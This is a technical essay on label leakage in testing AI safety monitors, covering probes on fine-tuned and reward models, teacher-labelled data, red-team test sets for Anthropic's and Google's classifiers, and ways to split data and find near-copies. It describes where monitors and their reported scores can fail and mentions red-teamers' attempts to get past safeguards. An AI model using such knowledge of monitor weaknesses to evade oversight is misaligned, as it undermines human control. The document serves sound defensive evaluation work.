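The same script found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in the preference data that Dong and colleagues assembled. ArmoRM is built on a reward model trained on that data, so RewardBench is a less independent test of ArmoRM than it appears. The overlap alone is unlikely to explain ArmoRM's lead of more than five points over that reward model, because the reward model was trained on the same data.

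### The same mistake in other sciences

Estimates of how many scientific papers are affected by leakage vary. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 survey counted 329. The 2023 journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counts 294, from 22 reviews in 17 fields. Their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. For one review of 62 radiology papers, the 2022 version counted all 62 as affected, while the running list counts 16. But most of the reviews examined only the text of papers and not their code, so they probably missed some errors.

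Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four break the separation between training and test data: having no test set, pre-processing the training and test data together, selecting features using both, and leaving duplicates in both sets. A fifth is using a feature that reveals the answer, such as blood-pressure medication in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the remaining three, the test set does not represent the cases of interest. It may predate the training data, share patients or other sources with the training data, or leave out difficult cases.

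Fine-tuning on the test labels breaks the separation between training and test data. It most resembles selecting features on the whole dataset, because in both cases the test labels affect what information the final classifier receives. The degraded pictures in MultiGAP-NRIQA correspond to having the same patients in both the training and test data.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Of 12 papers with complete code and data, four claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leaks, and fixing the leaks removed all or nearly all of the advantage.

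One of the four papers, by Muchlinski and colleagues, has a leak much like that of a leaky staged monitor. More than 95% of the values in the paper's test set were missing. The procedure that filled them in used the test labels as an input, so the filled-in values carried information about whether a war had occurred. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the paper's AUROC of 0.94 to within 0.01. When the missing values were filled in correctly, the AUROC was 0.64, below the 0.68 of the best logistic regression.

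Wang, in another of the four papers, reused a dataset in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values. Kapoor and Narayanan tested one of Wang's complex models on this file with nested cross-validation, which uses an inner loop to choose settings and an outer loop to measure accuracy. The AUROC was still 0.94. When they went back to the original data and filled in the missing values separately within each fold, the model's AUROC dropped to 0.82, while that of the best logistic regression barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81. Nested cross-validation did not reveal the leak because the labels had already influenced the file, just as they influence a file of activations from a model fine-tuned on them.

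The documentation for the R package *bioLeak* (2026) includes a deliberate example of label leakage. Adding one feature computed from the labels raises a model's cross-validated AUROC from 0.54 to 0.92, even though the folds are unchanged and each subject's data stays within a single fold.

Many shared pre-processing steps do far less damage. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, introduced different leaks into 2,047 tabular datasets and measured the effect on AUROC. Fitting a step such as rescaling on all the data changed AUROC by 0.005 or less on average. Choosing among models by their test scores added about 0.04, and copying test rows into the training data could add more than 0.07. Fitting a calibrator on all the data had little effect, even though it uses the labels. Roth explains that the bias from fitting such steps on all the data is roughly proportional to the number of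 fitted parameters divided by the number of examples, which is also the leverage in the coin-flip example. A fine-tuned language model has millions or billions of parameters, so these small effects don't show that its leakage is also small. Roth leaves open whether the results apply to text and images.

### What is known about safety probes

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a measurement of how much this leak inflates a safety probe's score on a fine-tuned language model. To measure it, researchers would fine-tune a model on safety labels, train a probe on its activations, and compare the probe's scores on seen and unseen examples.

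The closest experiment in computer security tests whole detectors. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) fine-tuned language models to find vulnerable code, adding between 20% and 100% of the test set to the training data. It measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged code that is vulnerable with the share of vulnerable code that the detector finds. F1 rose almost in a straight line with the leaked share, roughly as the weighted average of accuracy on seen and unseen examples predicts. The paper also found data leakage in 57% of the studies of language models and security that it reviewed.

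Zhou and Srikumar trained probes on fine-tuned language models, but for grammar and topic labels, and they report accuracy only on unseen examples. Fine-tuning a small BERT model lowered the probe's accuracy on one of five tasks, from 86.3% to 85.1%. The training and test activations had also diverged most on that task. One would expect this if a probe trained on seen examples learned something that did not hold for new ones, though Zhou and Srikumar caution against drawing conclusions from a single case.

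A leak can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested probes on pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. With a random split, one probe's accuracy was 24%, well below chance, because the training example closest to a test example often had the opposite label. Keeping each pair in the same part of the split raised the accuracy to 56%. The leak came from how the probe's own data was split, and no fine-tuning was involved.

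Many safety probes avoid the leak because they use activations from a model that was not fine-tuned on the probes' labels. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), for example, trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with labels from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. This test avoids the leak as long as Qwen's training did not include those labels. The preference data that Dong and colleagues assembled also includes PKU-SafeRLHF, so a probe on a reward model trained with that data could easily be tested on examples used to train the reward model.

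The two stages sometimes share data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used the same examples to train dishonesty probes and to supply prompts for fine-tuning the model. The fine-tuning aimed to change the probe's output, so label information could reach the model through the probe. Those examples should therefore count as seen data in any later test of a probe on the fine-tuned model.

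A safety probe built like DeepBIQ should have the same kind of error, because the mechanism isn't specific to images. The size of the error is much harder to predict. A drop of 0.14 in rank correlation has no fixed equivalent in AUROC, and metrics differ in how much a leak can inflate them. A leak could have added at most 0.09 to the average AUROC of McKenzie and colleagues' probes, but it could in principle have more than doubled the share of high-stakes cases that their best probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

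The effect was small in the video systems whose training stopped at the right time, but this may not hold for language models. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, a normal amount of fine-tuning made Llama-3 far more accurate on seen questions than on unseen ones. A developer who stops early should therefore still test the monitor on unseen examples.

A probe can also score lower on new data without a leak. It may learn to recognise the sources of its harmful examples and then do worse on prompts from elsewhere, even if no test label reached the model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell from a language model's activations which of 17 prompt datasets an example came from, with 86% to 97% accuracy depending on the representation. To measure the leak alone, the seen and unseen examples have to come from the same sources.

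## Listing every use of the labels

The first task for anyone who builds a monitor or judges a reported score is to list what every step learned from. The list usually shows leaks that can't be seen in the probe's own code.

### The label-use table

The table has one row for each part of the monitor that someone fitted or chose using data, and a last row for the test. Its columns record the examples, their labels, and who or what supplied the labels. In the version below, a developer has 1,000 numbered prompts that contractors labelled harmful or harmless, and 15,000 unlabelled prompts from users.

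| Part | Examples | Labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Web text, details unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning | Prompts 1–700 | Harmful or harmless | Contractors |
| Reward model | 80,000 public response pairs | Preferred response | The dataset's raters |
| Teacher | Prompts 1–1,000 | Harmful or harmless | Contractors |
| Probe | 5,000 user prompts | Probability of harm | Teacher |
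| Layer | Prompts 701–800 | Harmful or harmless | Contractors |
| Random seed | Prompts 701–800 | Harmful or harmless | Contractors |
| Combiner weight | Prompts 801–1,000 | Harmful or harmless | Contractors |
| Threshold | 10,000 other user prompts | All assumed harmless | Developer |
| Test | Prompts 801–1,000 | Harmful or harmless | Contractors |

The teacher is a larger classifier that labels examples for the probe to learn from. The combiner weight sets how much the probe's score counts relative to the reward model's.

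Readers can check the table for leakage by looking for the test prompts in the rows above the test row. Prompts 801–1,000 also appear in the combiner row, so the test labels were used to choose the weight. Readers can then check the last column for labels supplied by a model, because that model's own training examples count as used too. The probe's row lists only user prompts, but its labels came from the teacher, which was trained on all 1,000 labelled prompts, so the test labels may have reached the probe. The tracing is complete when every chain ends in a person, a fixed rule or an "unknown".

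A developer who compared only the fine-tuning and probe rows with the test row would have found no overlap.

The entries should identify individual examples rather than whole datasets, since two steps can use different parts of the same dataset. Noting each example's author, template or original prompt also helps, because near-copies count as the same example. If someone filtered the examples first, the table should record how.

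### Labels and examples supplied by other models

A hard label is a verdict, such as "harmful", while a soft label is a probability, such as 0.93. Developers often train small classifiers on a teacher model's soft labels because these show how uncertain each case is, but soft labels can also convey the labels the teacher was trained on.

In the coin-flip example, suppose the teacher is the least-squares regression fitted to all 1,000 random labels. The developer sets 200 examples aside and trains a second regression, the student, on the other 800, using the teacher's fitted values as soft labels. Each fitted value is an exact weighted sum of the 200 input features, and 800 examples are more than enough to work out 200 weights, so the student becomes identical to the teacher. Its AUROC on the 200 held-out examples is about 0.76, although it was never trained on their labels. If it had been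 trained on the original coin flips for the 800, it would have scored about 0.5. Rounding the teacher's scores to hard labels only lowers the student's AUROC to about 0.74. Having the teacher label entirely new examples doesn't help either, because the student can work out the same 200 weights from them.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, observed this in neural networks. They trained a teacher on random points, each randomly assigned one of three labels, until it had memorised them all, then trained students on 60% of the points. On the other 40%, students trained on the original labels were right about 30% of the time, roughly chance, compared with about 50% for students trained on the teacher's probabilities.

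They also ran an experiment on addition modulo 113 with a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained the teacher on 30% of all possible sums and stopped before it had learned to add in general. Given the teacher's soft labels for enough of those sums, a student answered all the rest of the teacher's training sums correctly, but it did no better than the teacher on sums the teacher had not seen. The leak was strongest when they smoothed the teacher's probabilities to make them less extreme. When the probabilities were close to 0 and 1, the student's results no longer depended on the teacher.

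*Data Laundering* (2024) shows the same effect on benchmarks. A teacher model was trained on a benchmark's test questions, and a student model learned from this teacher on a separate, legitimate training set. The student did better than chance on the test questions, even though it had never trained on them.

If the teacher labels the test set, the score measures the probe's agreement with the teacher. If the teacher is wrong in 10% of cases and the probe copies it perfectly, the probe will score 100% when its true accuracy is 90%.

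Synthetic examples need an entry for the model that wrote them, even if their labels are correct. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compares probes for high-stakes conversations trained on examples from different generators. The average AUROC was 0.900 with 590 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.842 with 590 from Llama-3.3-70B, which was no better than with 80 from Llama. If one model writes both the training and test examples, the two sets will share its wording habits and gaps, so the score may not reveal this kind of weakness in the training data.

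### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's current design for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses several of these parts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads the activations of the model it protects. It checks every exchange, meaning a user's messages with the model's response, and passes suspicious ones to a separate fine-tuned classifier. The system then combines the two scores. For the experiments on stored exchanges, the table looks like this:

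| Part | Examples | Labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model, Claude Sonnet 4 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Teacher, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Probe | About 25% of the training exchanges | Probability of harm | Teacher |
| Separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mainly synthetic exchanges | Harmful or harmless | Synthetic-data pipeline |
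| Combiner weight | Test exchanges | Harmful or not | Language-model graders |
| Threshold | WildChat, a public set of chats | None; set to flag 0.1% | – |
| Test | About 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers | Harmful or not | Language-model graders |

Red-teamers test a system by trying to get past its safeguards. The test set excludes every red-teamer whose exchanges had been used to train a classifier. This is stricter than excluding individual exchanges, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The test labels also come from a separate source. Graders compared each response with key points drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards, so a probe could not score well merely by matching its teacher's outputs.

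Red-teamers in these campaigns all work on the same eight target questions, so a classifier may still have trained on other people's attempts at the questions in the test.

Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the teacher had trained on the exchanges it labelled for the probe. If it had, its probabilities for them would probably be too close to 0 or 1, and the probe would learn less about doubtful cases. That could make the probe worse but would not inflate its score on exchanges from other people. They also found that the probe performed similarly when trained on the pipeline's own hard labels, which bypass the teacher. The missing entry therefore matters little here, as long as "never trained a classifier" covers the teacher too.

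The choice of combiner weight is a clearer fault. For each pair of classifiers, they chose the weight that let the fewest attacks through on the test exchanges. A weight of 0 or 1 amounts to using one classifier alone, so a pair can never do worse on the test than its better member. Some of the reported gain could be luck. But giving the probe and the separate classifier equal weight, which needs no test data, came close to the best result. They tuned the weight for the pair of two separate classifiers the same way, and that pair gained much less. The conclusion that a probe adds something useful therefore doesn't depend on the tuning.

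They used the same test exchanges to compare numbers of layers, training objectives and window lengths for averaging the probe's scores. The best probe, which reads every layer, let through about 1.4% of attacks. The true rate is probably slightly higher, because they report no separate set of exchanges for making these choices.

The production system had a better test because red-teamers attacked it after it was built, so no labels from their attempts could have influenced it. The system guards a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In about 1,736 hours and roughly 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that obtains detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

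This result is fair but imprecise. An earlier system without a probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000. Finding one in the new system shows that it is at least roughly as robust at much lower cost, but is weak evidence that it is more robust.

New data also helped check the threshold. An earlier classifier, set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.038% of real traffic in its first week.

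### The earlier study of representation re-use

In their 2025 study of ways to reuse a model's activations, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes and partly retrained models on about 70,000 prompts. Claude 3.5 models wrote these from a list of permitted and restricted topics, and half the prompts were requests for information about biological weapons. The researchers varied the prompts with "transformations", such as translation into other languages.

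About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were variations on a fixed set of questions, made with both transformations used in training and new ones. The headline score combines both kinds, so it partly measures how well a classifier recognises the kinds of rewriting it trained on. A separate score for the new transformations would have measured how well it handles unfamiliar rewriting, which matters more for deployment.

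One of the researchers' own findings suggests that familiarity does not explain the ranking of the methods. The partly retrained models did much worse on data like the training set than fully trained models with similar test performance. If test performance had depended mainly on familiarity with the training data, the partly retrained models should have done worse on the test too. The in-distribution comparison is fair because training made a single pass through the data and the researchers measured the loss on the last 100 batches, which the models had not trained on before.

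Another 2,500 harmful test prompts came from red-teamers. The study includes only prompts that drew a harmful response according to an output classifier from Anthropic's previous system, so it omits those whose harmful responses the classifier missed. Suppose 3,000 prompts drew harmful responses, the classifier recognised 2,500 of them, and a probe catches 90% of those but only half of the other 500. The measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate would be about 83%.

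The size of this bias depends on whether the probe and the output classifier tend to miss the same cases. Both were trained on versions of the same synthetic data, which makes this more likely. But the output classifier was applied to responses and the probes to prompts, so their errors may differ. To find out, someone would have to label a sample of the exchanges that the output classifier marked as harmless.

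Cunningham and colleagues chose the strength of the probes' penalty on large weights in a previous experiment on similar data, so the final test did not influence that choice, provided the examples differ. They chose the learning rate for the partly retrained models from early experiments, aiming for the best test performance, but they don't say whether those experiments used the final test prompts. They reported results for every number of retrained layers and found no clear trend, so their choice of a single layer for the headline comparison did not come from a search for the highest score.

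They also caution that the red-teamers had been attacking other models and knew nothing of these probes. Even a test with no label leakage would not show how the probes perform against people trying to evade them.

### Google's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their labels distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, and come either from security experts or from how the team constructed or collected the prompts. The monitored model's own training data are undisclosed. For the other parts, the entries are:

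| Part | Data used to fit or choose it |
|---|---|
| Probe weights | 3,175 training prompts |
| Random seed | Validation prompts |
| Threshold | Validation prompts |
| Architecture found by automated search | Training and validation prompts, plus some long prompts otherwise kept for testing |
| Architecture featured in the paper | Test results |
| Thresholds for consulting a language model | Test prompts |

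The team kept the training, validation and test prompts separate and also used different kinds of prompts in each set. The harmless training traffic came from one Google product and the rest from another. The validation set used non-coding prompts, and the test set used coding prompts. A threshold that suited only one kind of traffic would therefore have done badly on the test.

To build long test prompts, the team placed short harmful requests among large amounts of code. They then checked for near-copies and removed 1,711 of the 2,147 prompts, leaving 436, because the removed prompts matched requests in the training data of short prompts. Comparing whole prompts would not have found these matches, because the surrounding code made each prompt different.

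The entry in the random seed row matters because the choice of seed can change the reported error. The team trained each architecture with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For one of the best architectures, the seed they kept had a test error of 0.025 on their weighted measure, while the median seed had 0.031 and the best had 0.019. Choosing the seed by test score would have lowered the reported error by about a quarter, but there would have been no reason to think the resulting probe was better.

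In the architecture rows, selection and testing are less separate. The automated search, in which a language model proposed about 2,500 designs, used some of the long prompts as feedback. Kramár and colleagues disclose this, and the resulting designs performed strongly when tried on another model and 12 other datasets. The team designed its featured probe itself but selected it after comparing test results. The probe's test error was 2.64%, against 6.18% for a simple linear probe, and choosing among about a dozen designs can't explain a gap that wide. The order of the leading designs is much less certain, since the featured probe beat the search's best design only 51% of the time in the team's resampling analysis.

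They also chose when to consult a language model by sweeping thresholds on the test data. They argue that this is acceptable because they varied only one parameter. But the sweep includes never and always consulting the model, so its best result can't be worse than either, as with Anthropic's combiner weight. Their confidence intervals mostly overlap, and the advantage of combining the probe with the language model needs confirmation on new prompts.

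The error measure can also be chosen after seeing results. The team changed the measure's weights once, because the original ones led to too many missed attacks, and published both sets of results. Their probe had a lower error than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash under the original weights (0.88% against 1.32%), but a higher error under the final weights (2.64% against 2.04%).

### Probes on reward models

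When a probe reads a reward model's activations, the preference labels used to train the reward model belong in the table. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the final layer of many frozen public reward models. One task was to tell harmful answers from harmless ones in PKU-SafeRLHF, with 12,215 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. Five other tasks used ratings from the HelpSteer dataset for properties such as correctness and verbosity.

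Training on preferences often seemed to help. On the harmlessness task, a classifier on the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B was 90.9% accurate, compared with 80.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was built from. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B showed no gain, with 67.3% accuracy compared with 68.6% for the model it was built from. Accuracy alone does not show whether a gain arose because preference training taught the model something general about harm or because the model had already trained on the benchmark's labels.

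Huo and colleagues describe three precautions against contamination. They plan to release their training data so that others can avoid it, they left out reward models known to have trained on similar datasets, and they tested on the original datasets' validation splits, which developers normally don't train on.

The validation split is the most useful precaution for the score, but it doesn't keep the classifier from training on examples the reward model has already seen. This would happen with a reward model trained on the rest of PKU-SafeRLHF, and it could make the classifier worse and the reward model's benchmark score too low.

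Labels may have leaked in this benchmark. It includes the reward model of Dong and colleagues, whose preference data contain PKU-SafeRLHF, and ArmoRM, which is built on that model, so the exclusions were incomplete. Both models scored 83.2% on harmlessness, against 77.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Whether the overlap raised or lowered their score depends on which split the reward model was trained on.

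The comparison models' training histories also have gaps. Huo and colleagues say these models were not trained on preference data, but Meta used human preferences to tune its Llama chat models. The comparison models' entries in the table should read "unknown" rather than "none".

The training data is much clearer for the ten reward models that Huo and colleagues trained themselves. They used between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection, so anyone can compare those pairs with the benchmark. Across these models, a reward model's accuracy on each property correlated above 0.8 with how well language models trained against it did on that property.

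### When the training data are undisclosed

Developers often describe a released model's training data only in outline, and any gaps in that description carry over to models built on it. For example, ArmoRM's table has to include the data used to train Dong and colleagues' reward model and Llama 3. Using an official test split doesn't fully prevent leakage, because some developers train on every split. Others may not know everything they trained on. In the Skywork-Reward case, benchmark prompts probably got in through a language model that generated training data.

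The safest remedy is to test on examples that were written and labelled after the developer finished training the model and that are not rewrites of older public prompts. Anthropic's new round of red-teaming meets the timing condition on a scale few others could match, but a few hundred new prompts are enough to reveal a large discrepancy.

If new text is hard to obtain, new labels on existing text are a partial substitute. Huo and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers from PKU-SafeRLHF for fairness and ethics. A reward model released before then could not have trained on those labels. It might still have trained on harmfulness labels for the same answers, which could leak information about the new labels because harmful answers are often unethical too.

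A comparison with a better-documented model can help interpret a suspicious score. Suppose a probe on a model with undisclosed training data scores ten points higher on a public benchmark than a probe on an open model whose training data are known. If the lead stays about the same on new prompts of the same kind, a leak probably doesn't explain it. If the lead disappears, the public score should not be used to choose between the models.

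A published score should come with its table, including the rows marked "unknown". The score from the public benchmark can still be useful for comparison with earlier work, but the decision about whether to deploy should be based on the score on new examples.

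## Splitting the data so that the test cases are new to every stage

A developer who knows where the labels will be used can plan the split before any training starts. She decides what will be new when the monitor is in use, groups the examples by that unit, and sets whole groups aside for the test. She then divides the remaining groups between the first stage and the second. She should draw the split once and store it in a file that every training script reads. Drawing a new split for the second stage apparently caused one of the leaks in the video-quality systems.

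### Choosing what will be new

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to answer this question before choosing a splitting method. Their examples are medical. For example, if a model will read brain recordings from new patients, all of each patient's recordings belong on the same side of the split.

For a safety monitor, the unit of splitting could be a prompt, a user, a jailbreak template or a whole family of attacks. If the monitor is for a company's own staff, most new prompts will come from known people, so a split by prompt may be fair. A public chatbot gets prompts from new users, so all of one user's prompts should go on the same side of the split. Anthropic's split by red-teamer follows the same reasoning.

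The choice of unit limits what the score can measure. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) builds six large datasets and chooses a unit for each that is never divided between splits. For true and false statements, the unit is the relation, so a probe might train on birthplaces and be tested on marriages. A second dataset puts many of the same facts into ten styles of conversation in which a user asserts something and the assistant agrees. Every fact appears in all ten styles, so the test covers new relations in styles the probe has already seen.

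Splitting the data by a stricter unit can lower the score a great deal. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained probes for malicious prompts on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The study did not fine-tune these models on the probes' labels, so the gap mostly reflects similarities among prompts from the same dataset.

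Holding out a whole dataset may not be enough if another dataset contains similar cases. AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the study's datasets, contain similar openly harmful requests. When the study held out one dataset at a time, each of these was in the training data while the other was tested, and accuracy on openly harmful requests was 71.1%. It fell to 44.6% when the study held out entire categories of attack.

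Sometimes the stricter split makes little difference. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a classifier on disguised attacks assembled from interchangeable parts, such as six lead-in phrases and five encodings. Accuracy was 97.6% on attacks whose parts were all new and 97.2% on attacks that reused parts from training. But the training data contained no harmless prompts in encoded or split-up form, so the classifier could have learned to flag any prompt in those forms. Testing for this shortcut requires harmless prompts in the same forms, not just attacks built from new parts.

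Requiring test cases to be new in two ways at once uses up data quickly. Suppose a developer has 50 templates, each filled with the same 50 questions, and reserves ten templates and ten questions for the test. Only 4% of the prompts combine a reserved template with a reserved question, and 64% combine an unreserved template with an unreserved question. The other 32% have one reserved part and one unreserved part, so she has to leave them out of both training and testing.

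### Why a row-by-row split fails

Suppose 10,000 labelled prompts come from 1,000 original requests, each worded in ten ways. A developer picks 20% of the prompts at random for the test set, without grouping them by request. The chance that none of a test prompt's nine other wordings is in the training data is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million, so practically every test prompt has a near-copy in training.

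*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) faced this problem with a classifier that judges whether responses are harmful. Sixteen models had answered every question, so each question appeared up to 16 times, or more if several attack techniques used it. The study kept all rows with the same question in one fold and balanced the share of harmful responses across folds.

A row-by-row split makes the score too high when relatives have the same label, as they usually do, but can make it too low when they have opposite labels. The latter happened in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, the August 2026 study mentioned earlier, whose probe had to detect when a text contradicts a language model's memory. The training data, 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, came in pairs. One version of each example contained a swapped answer that conflicted with the model's memory, and the other did not.

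At layer 8, the probe's accuracy was 24.4% with a random split of the rows and 56% with a split that kept both versions of each example on the same side. The best layer reached about 88%.

A small example shows how a probe can do worse than guessing. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for the content that both versions in a pair share and one for the conflict. One version is (10, 1), labelled "conflict", and the other is (10, −1), labelled "no conflict". If only the first version is in the training data, one training step from zero gives the probe weights proportional to (10, 1). The second version then scores 10 × 10 − 1 × 1 = 99, so the probe confidently misclassifies it as a conflict. If both versions are in the training data, the shared content appears once under each label and cancels out. The weights become proportional to (0, 2), so the probe uses only the conflict number.

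At layer 8 the conflict was barely detectable even with the correct split, so the shared content could easily dominate. The paper warns against using accuracy from a leaky split to choose a layer. A dataset that mixes both types of relatives is even riskier, because the two errors can partly cancel and produce a plausible score.

### Finding the near-copies nobody recorded

Grouping by template or author works only if someone recorded them. Developers have to search for the remaining near-copies, usually by flagging any training text that shares, say, 13 consecutive words with a test example. This is fast, but it misses near-copies that have been reworded.

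*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score. The team had a language model reword the questions in MMLU, a test of academic subjects, so that word matching no longer found them. Llama 2 13B scored 54.8% on the original questions before training on the reworded ones and 85.9% after. Training on Chinese translations of the questions raised the score to 80.9%.

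They solved this by comparing embeddings, vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar training texts and asked a strong language model whether any was a copy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a recent version that finds similar texts using both word matching and embeddings. NVIDIA tested this version on more than 10,000 altered benchmark questions, including paraphrases and translations. It caught 87.5% of those from a test of command-line tasks and 79.1% of those from a graduate science test, and wrongly flagged only one unrelated question. Even a good current method may therefore miss about an eighth to a fifth of disguised copies.

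A similarity cut-off without the second check is less reliable. *DecomposeRL* (2026) removes training claims whose similarity to a held-out claim is at least 0.90, because its word-based method misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that 60% to 85% of sampled programming-problem pairs with similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, so a cut-off at that level would also discard many examples that are not duplicates. They also tested the standard methods from published model releases on confirmed duplicates, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

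When a language model has rewritten the data, finding no matching text is therefore only weak evidence that the test cases are new. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a monitor for AI agents on tasks that GPT-5.4 had rewritten from public benchmarks. They found that these tasks shared no run of ten or more words with their two test benchmarks, and took this as a sign that the monitor generalises rather than memorises. The tasks came from other benchmarks, so there is no particular reason to suspect copies, but the check could not have found reworded copies.

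Copies are easier to find before the text is rewritten. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a project that translates training text into 36 languages, removed benchmark matches from the English originals used in its training comparison, because word matching can miss translated copies. A developer who produces variants of her own prompts can do even better by giving each variant the identifier of its original.

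When a search finds near-copies, the developer can put them in one group instead of deleting them, which keeps their labels. She should do this before splitting the data, because a second-stage example isn't fully new if the first stage trained on a paraphrase of it. If someone else has already trained the first stage, she can only remove the matching examples from the second stage and the test set.

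Holding out a whole dataset does not replace this search, because a prompt that appears in two datasets is still in the training data when only one is held out. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, 10.5% of examples were exact duplicates of examples in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* nevertheless says holding out datasets eliminates this leak.

Removing every copy may not be enough either. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model, on duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not rise on a related benchmark, although the model scored close to chance there. The model had apparently learned something about how MuSR's questions are made.

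If one template or language model generated all of a monitor's harmful examples, and real attacks are likely to come from elsewhere, the developer should hold out whole templates or generators for testing. Some public jailbreak templates appear in real traffic. For those, it is also fair to test on new prompts in a known template, but the developer should report the two scores separately.

### Dividing 10,000 labelled prompts

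Suppose the developer's 10,000 prompts are half harmful and half harmless, and she has grouped them by original request. She sets aside groups containing 2,000 prompts for the test. The other 8,000 can be used in several ways:

| Design | First stage learns from | Probe learns from | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data | 6,000 | 2,000 others | 2,000 |
| Separate data, equal shares | 4,000 | 4,000 others | 2,000 |
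| Shared data | 8,000 | The same 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Probe on the base model | None | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The test is fair in every row, but the designs differ in how good the monitor is likely to be and how easily the developer can choose its settings.

Wu and Wei offer a way to estimate what labels are worth to a probe. They trained probes on 20 frozen models with between 32 and a million labels and fitted a formula to the error, defined as 1 minus the AUROC. For Qwen2.5-7B, judging whether statements are true, it comes to roughly

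error = 0.10 + 0.40 × 1,230 / (1,230 + number of labels).

The 0.10 is the error that remains no matter how many labels the probe gets. The formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.75 with 2,000 labels, 0.81 with 4,000 and 0.85 with 8,000. Using all 10,000 would add only about 0.01, so holding out a test set lowers the predicted AUROC very little. Giving the probe 2,000 labels instead of 8,000 lowers it about ten times as much.

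These figures are only a guide. The formula's predictions differed from the measured errors by 0.03 on average, and the task was deliberately hard. On some public safety datasets, probes were already close to their best performance with 32 labels, so dividing the data would barely affect them. A probe on a fine-tuned model may also need fewer labels than one on a frozen model, because the fine-tuned model has already learned much of the task.

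The main advantage of separate data is that the probe trains on activations like those it will process in use. The developer can also choose the layer and other settings by cross-validating on the probe's share of the data, since the first stage was not trained on it. But both stages get fewer labels. This design suits a second stage with very few parameters to fit, such as one weight for combining two scores, which may need only a few hundred examples.

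Training both stages on the same data lets each use all 8,000 labels. However, the probe may be worse if it is trained on examples the first stage was trained on, and the developer can't choose the probe's settings fairly without setting aside more groups. Out-of-fold predictions can avoid the problem, but they require training the first stage several times.

A probe on the base model avoids the conflict, provided the base model was not trained on the labels earlier. The probe can use all 8,000 labels, and cross-validation that keeps each group whole gives a fair basis for choosing settings. The monitor loses any benefit from fine-tuning, but that benefit was very small in the video-quality systems.

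The probe may keep working if the model is fine-tuned later. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on base models from four families had similar AUROCs on two later versions, a chat model and a reasoning model, even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

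It also matters which token the activations come from. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained probes before fine-tuning and applied them afterwards to models tuned on harmless data. At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. At the last token of the chat template, which comes after the request, they kept 38% of the separation in models whose refusals had weakened. Retraining the probe at that token raised this to 67%.

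The base-model probe is a sensible starting point because it is the simplest to build and test. The developer can compare it with a fine-tuned pipeline on groups that the fine-tuning did not use, and keep the more complex design only if it is clearly better. She should make this comparison before opening the test set.

### How many harmless cases the test needs

Operators often want a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and checking a rate that low takes many harmless examples. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in 3,000 independent harmless cases is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a monitor raises no false alarms in 3,000 such cases, its rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit after no false alarms is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

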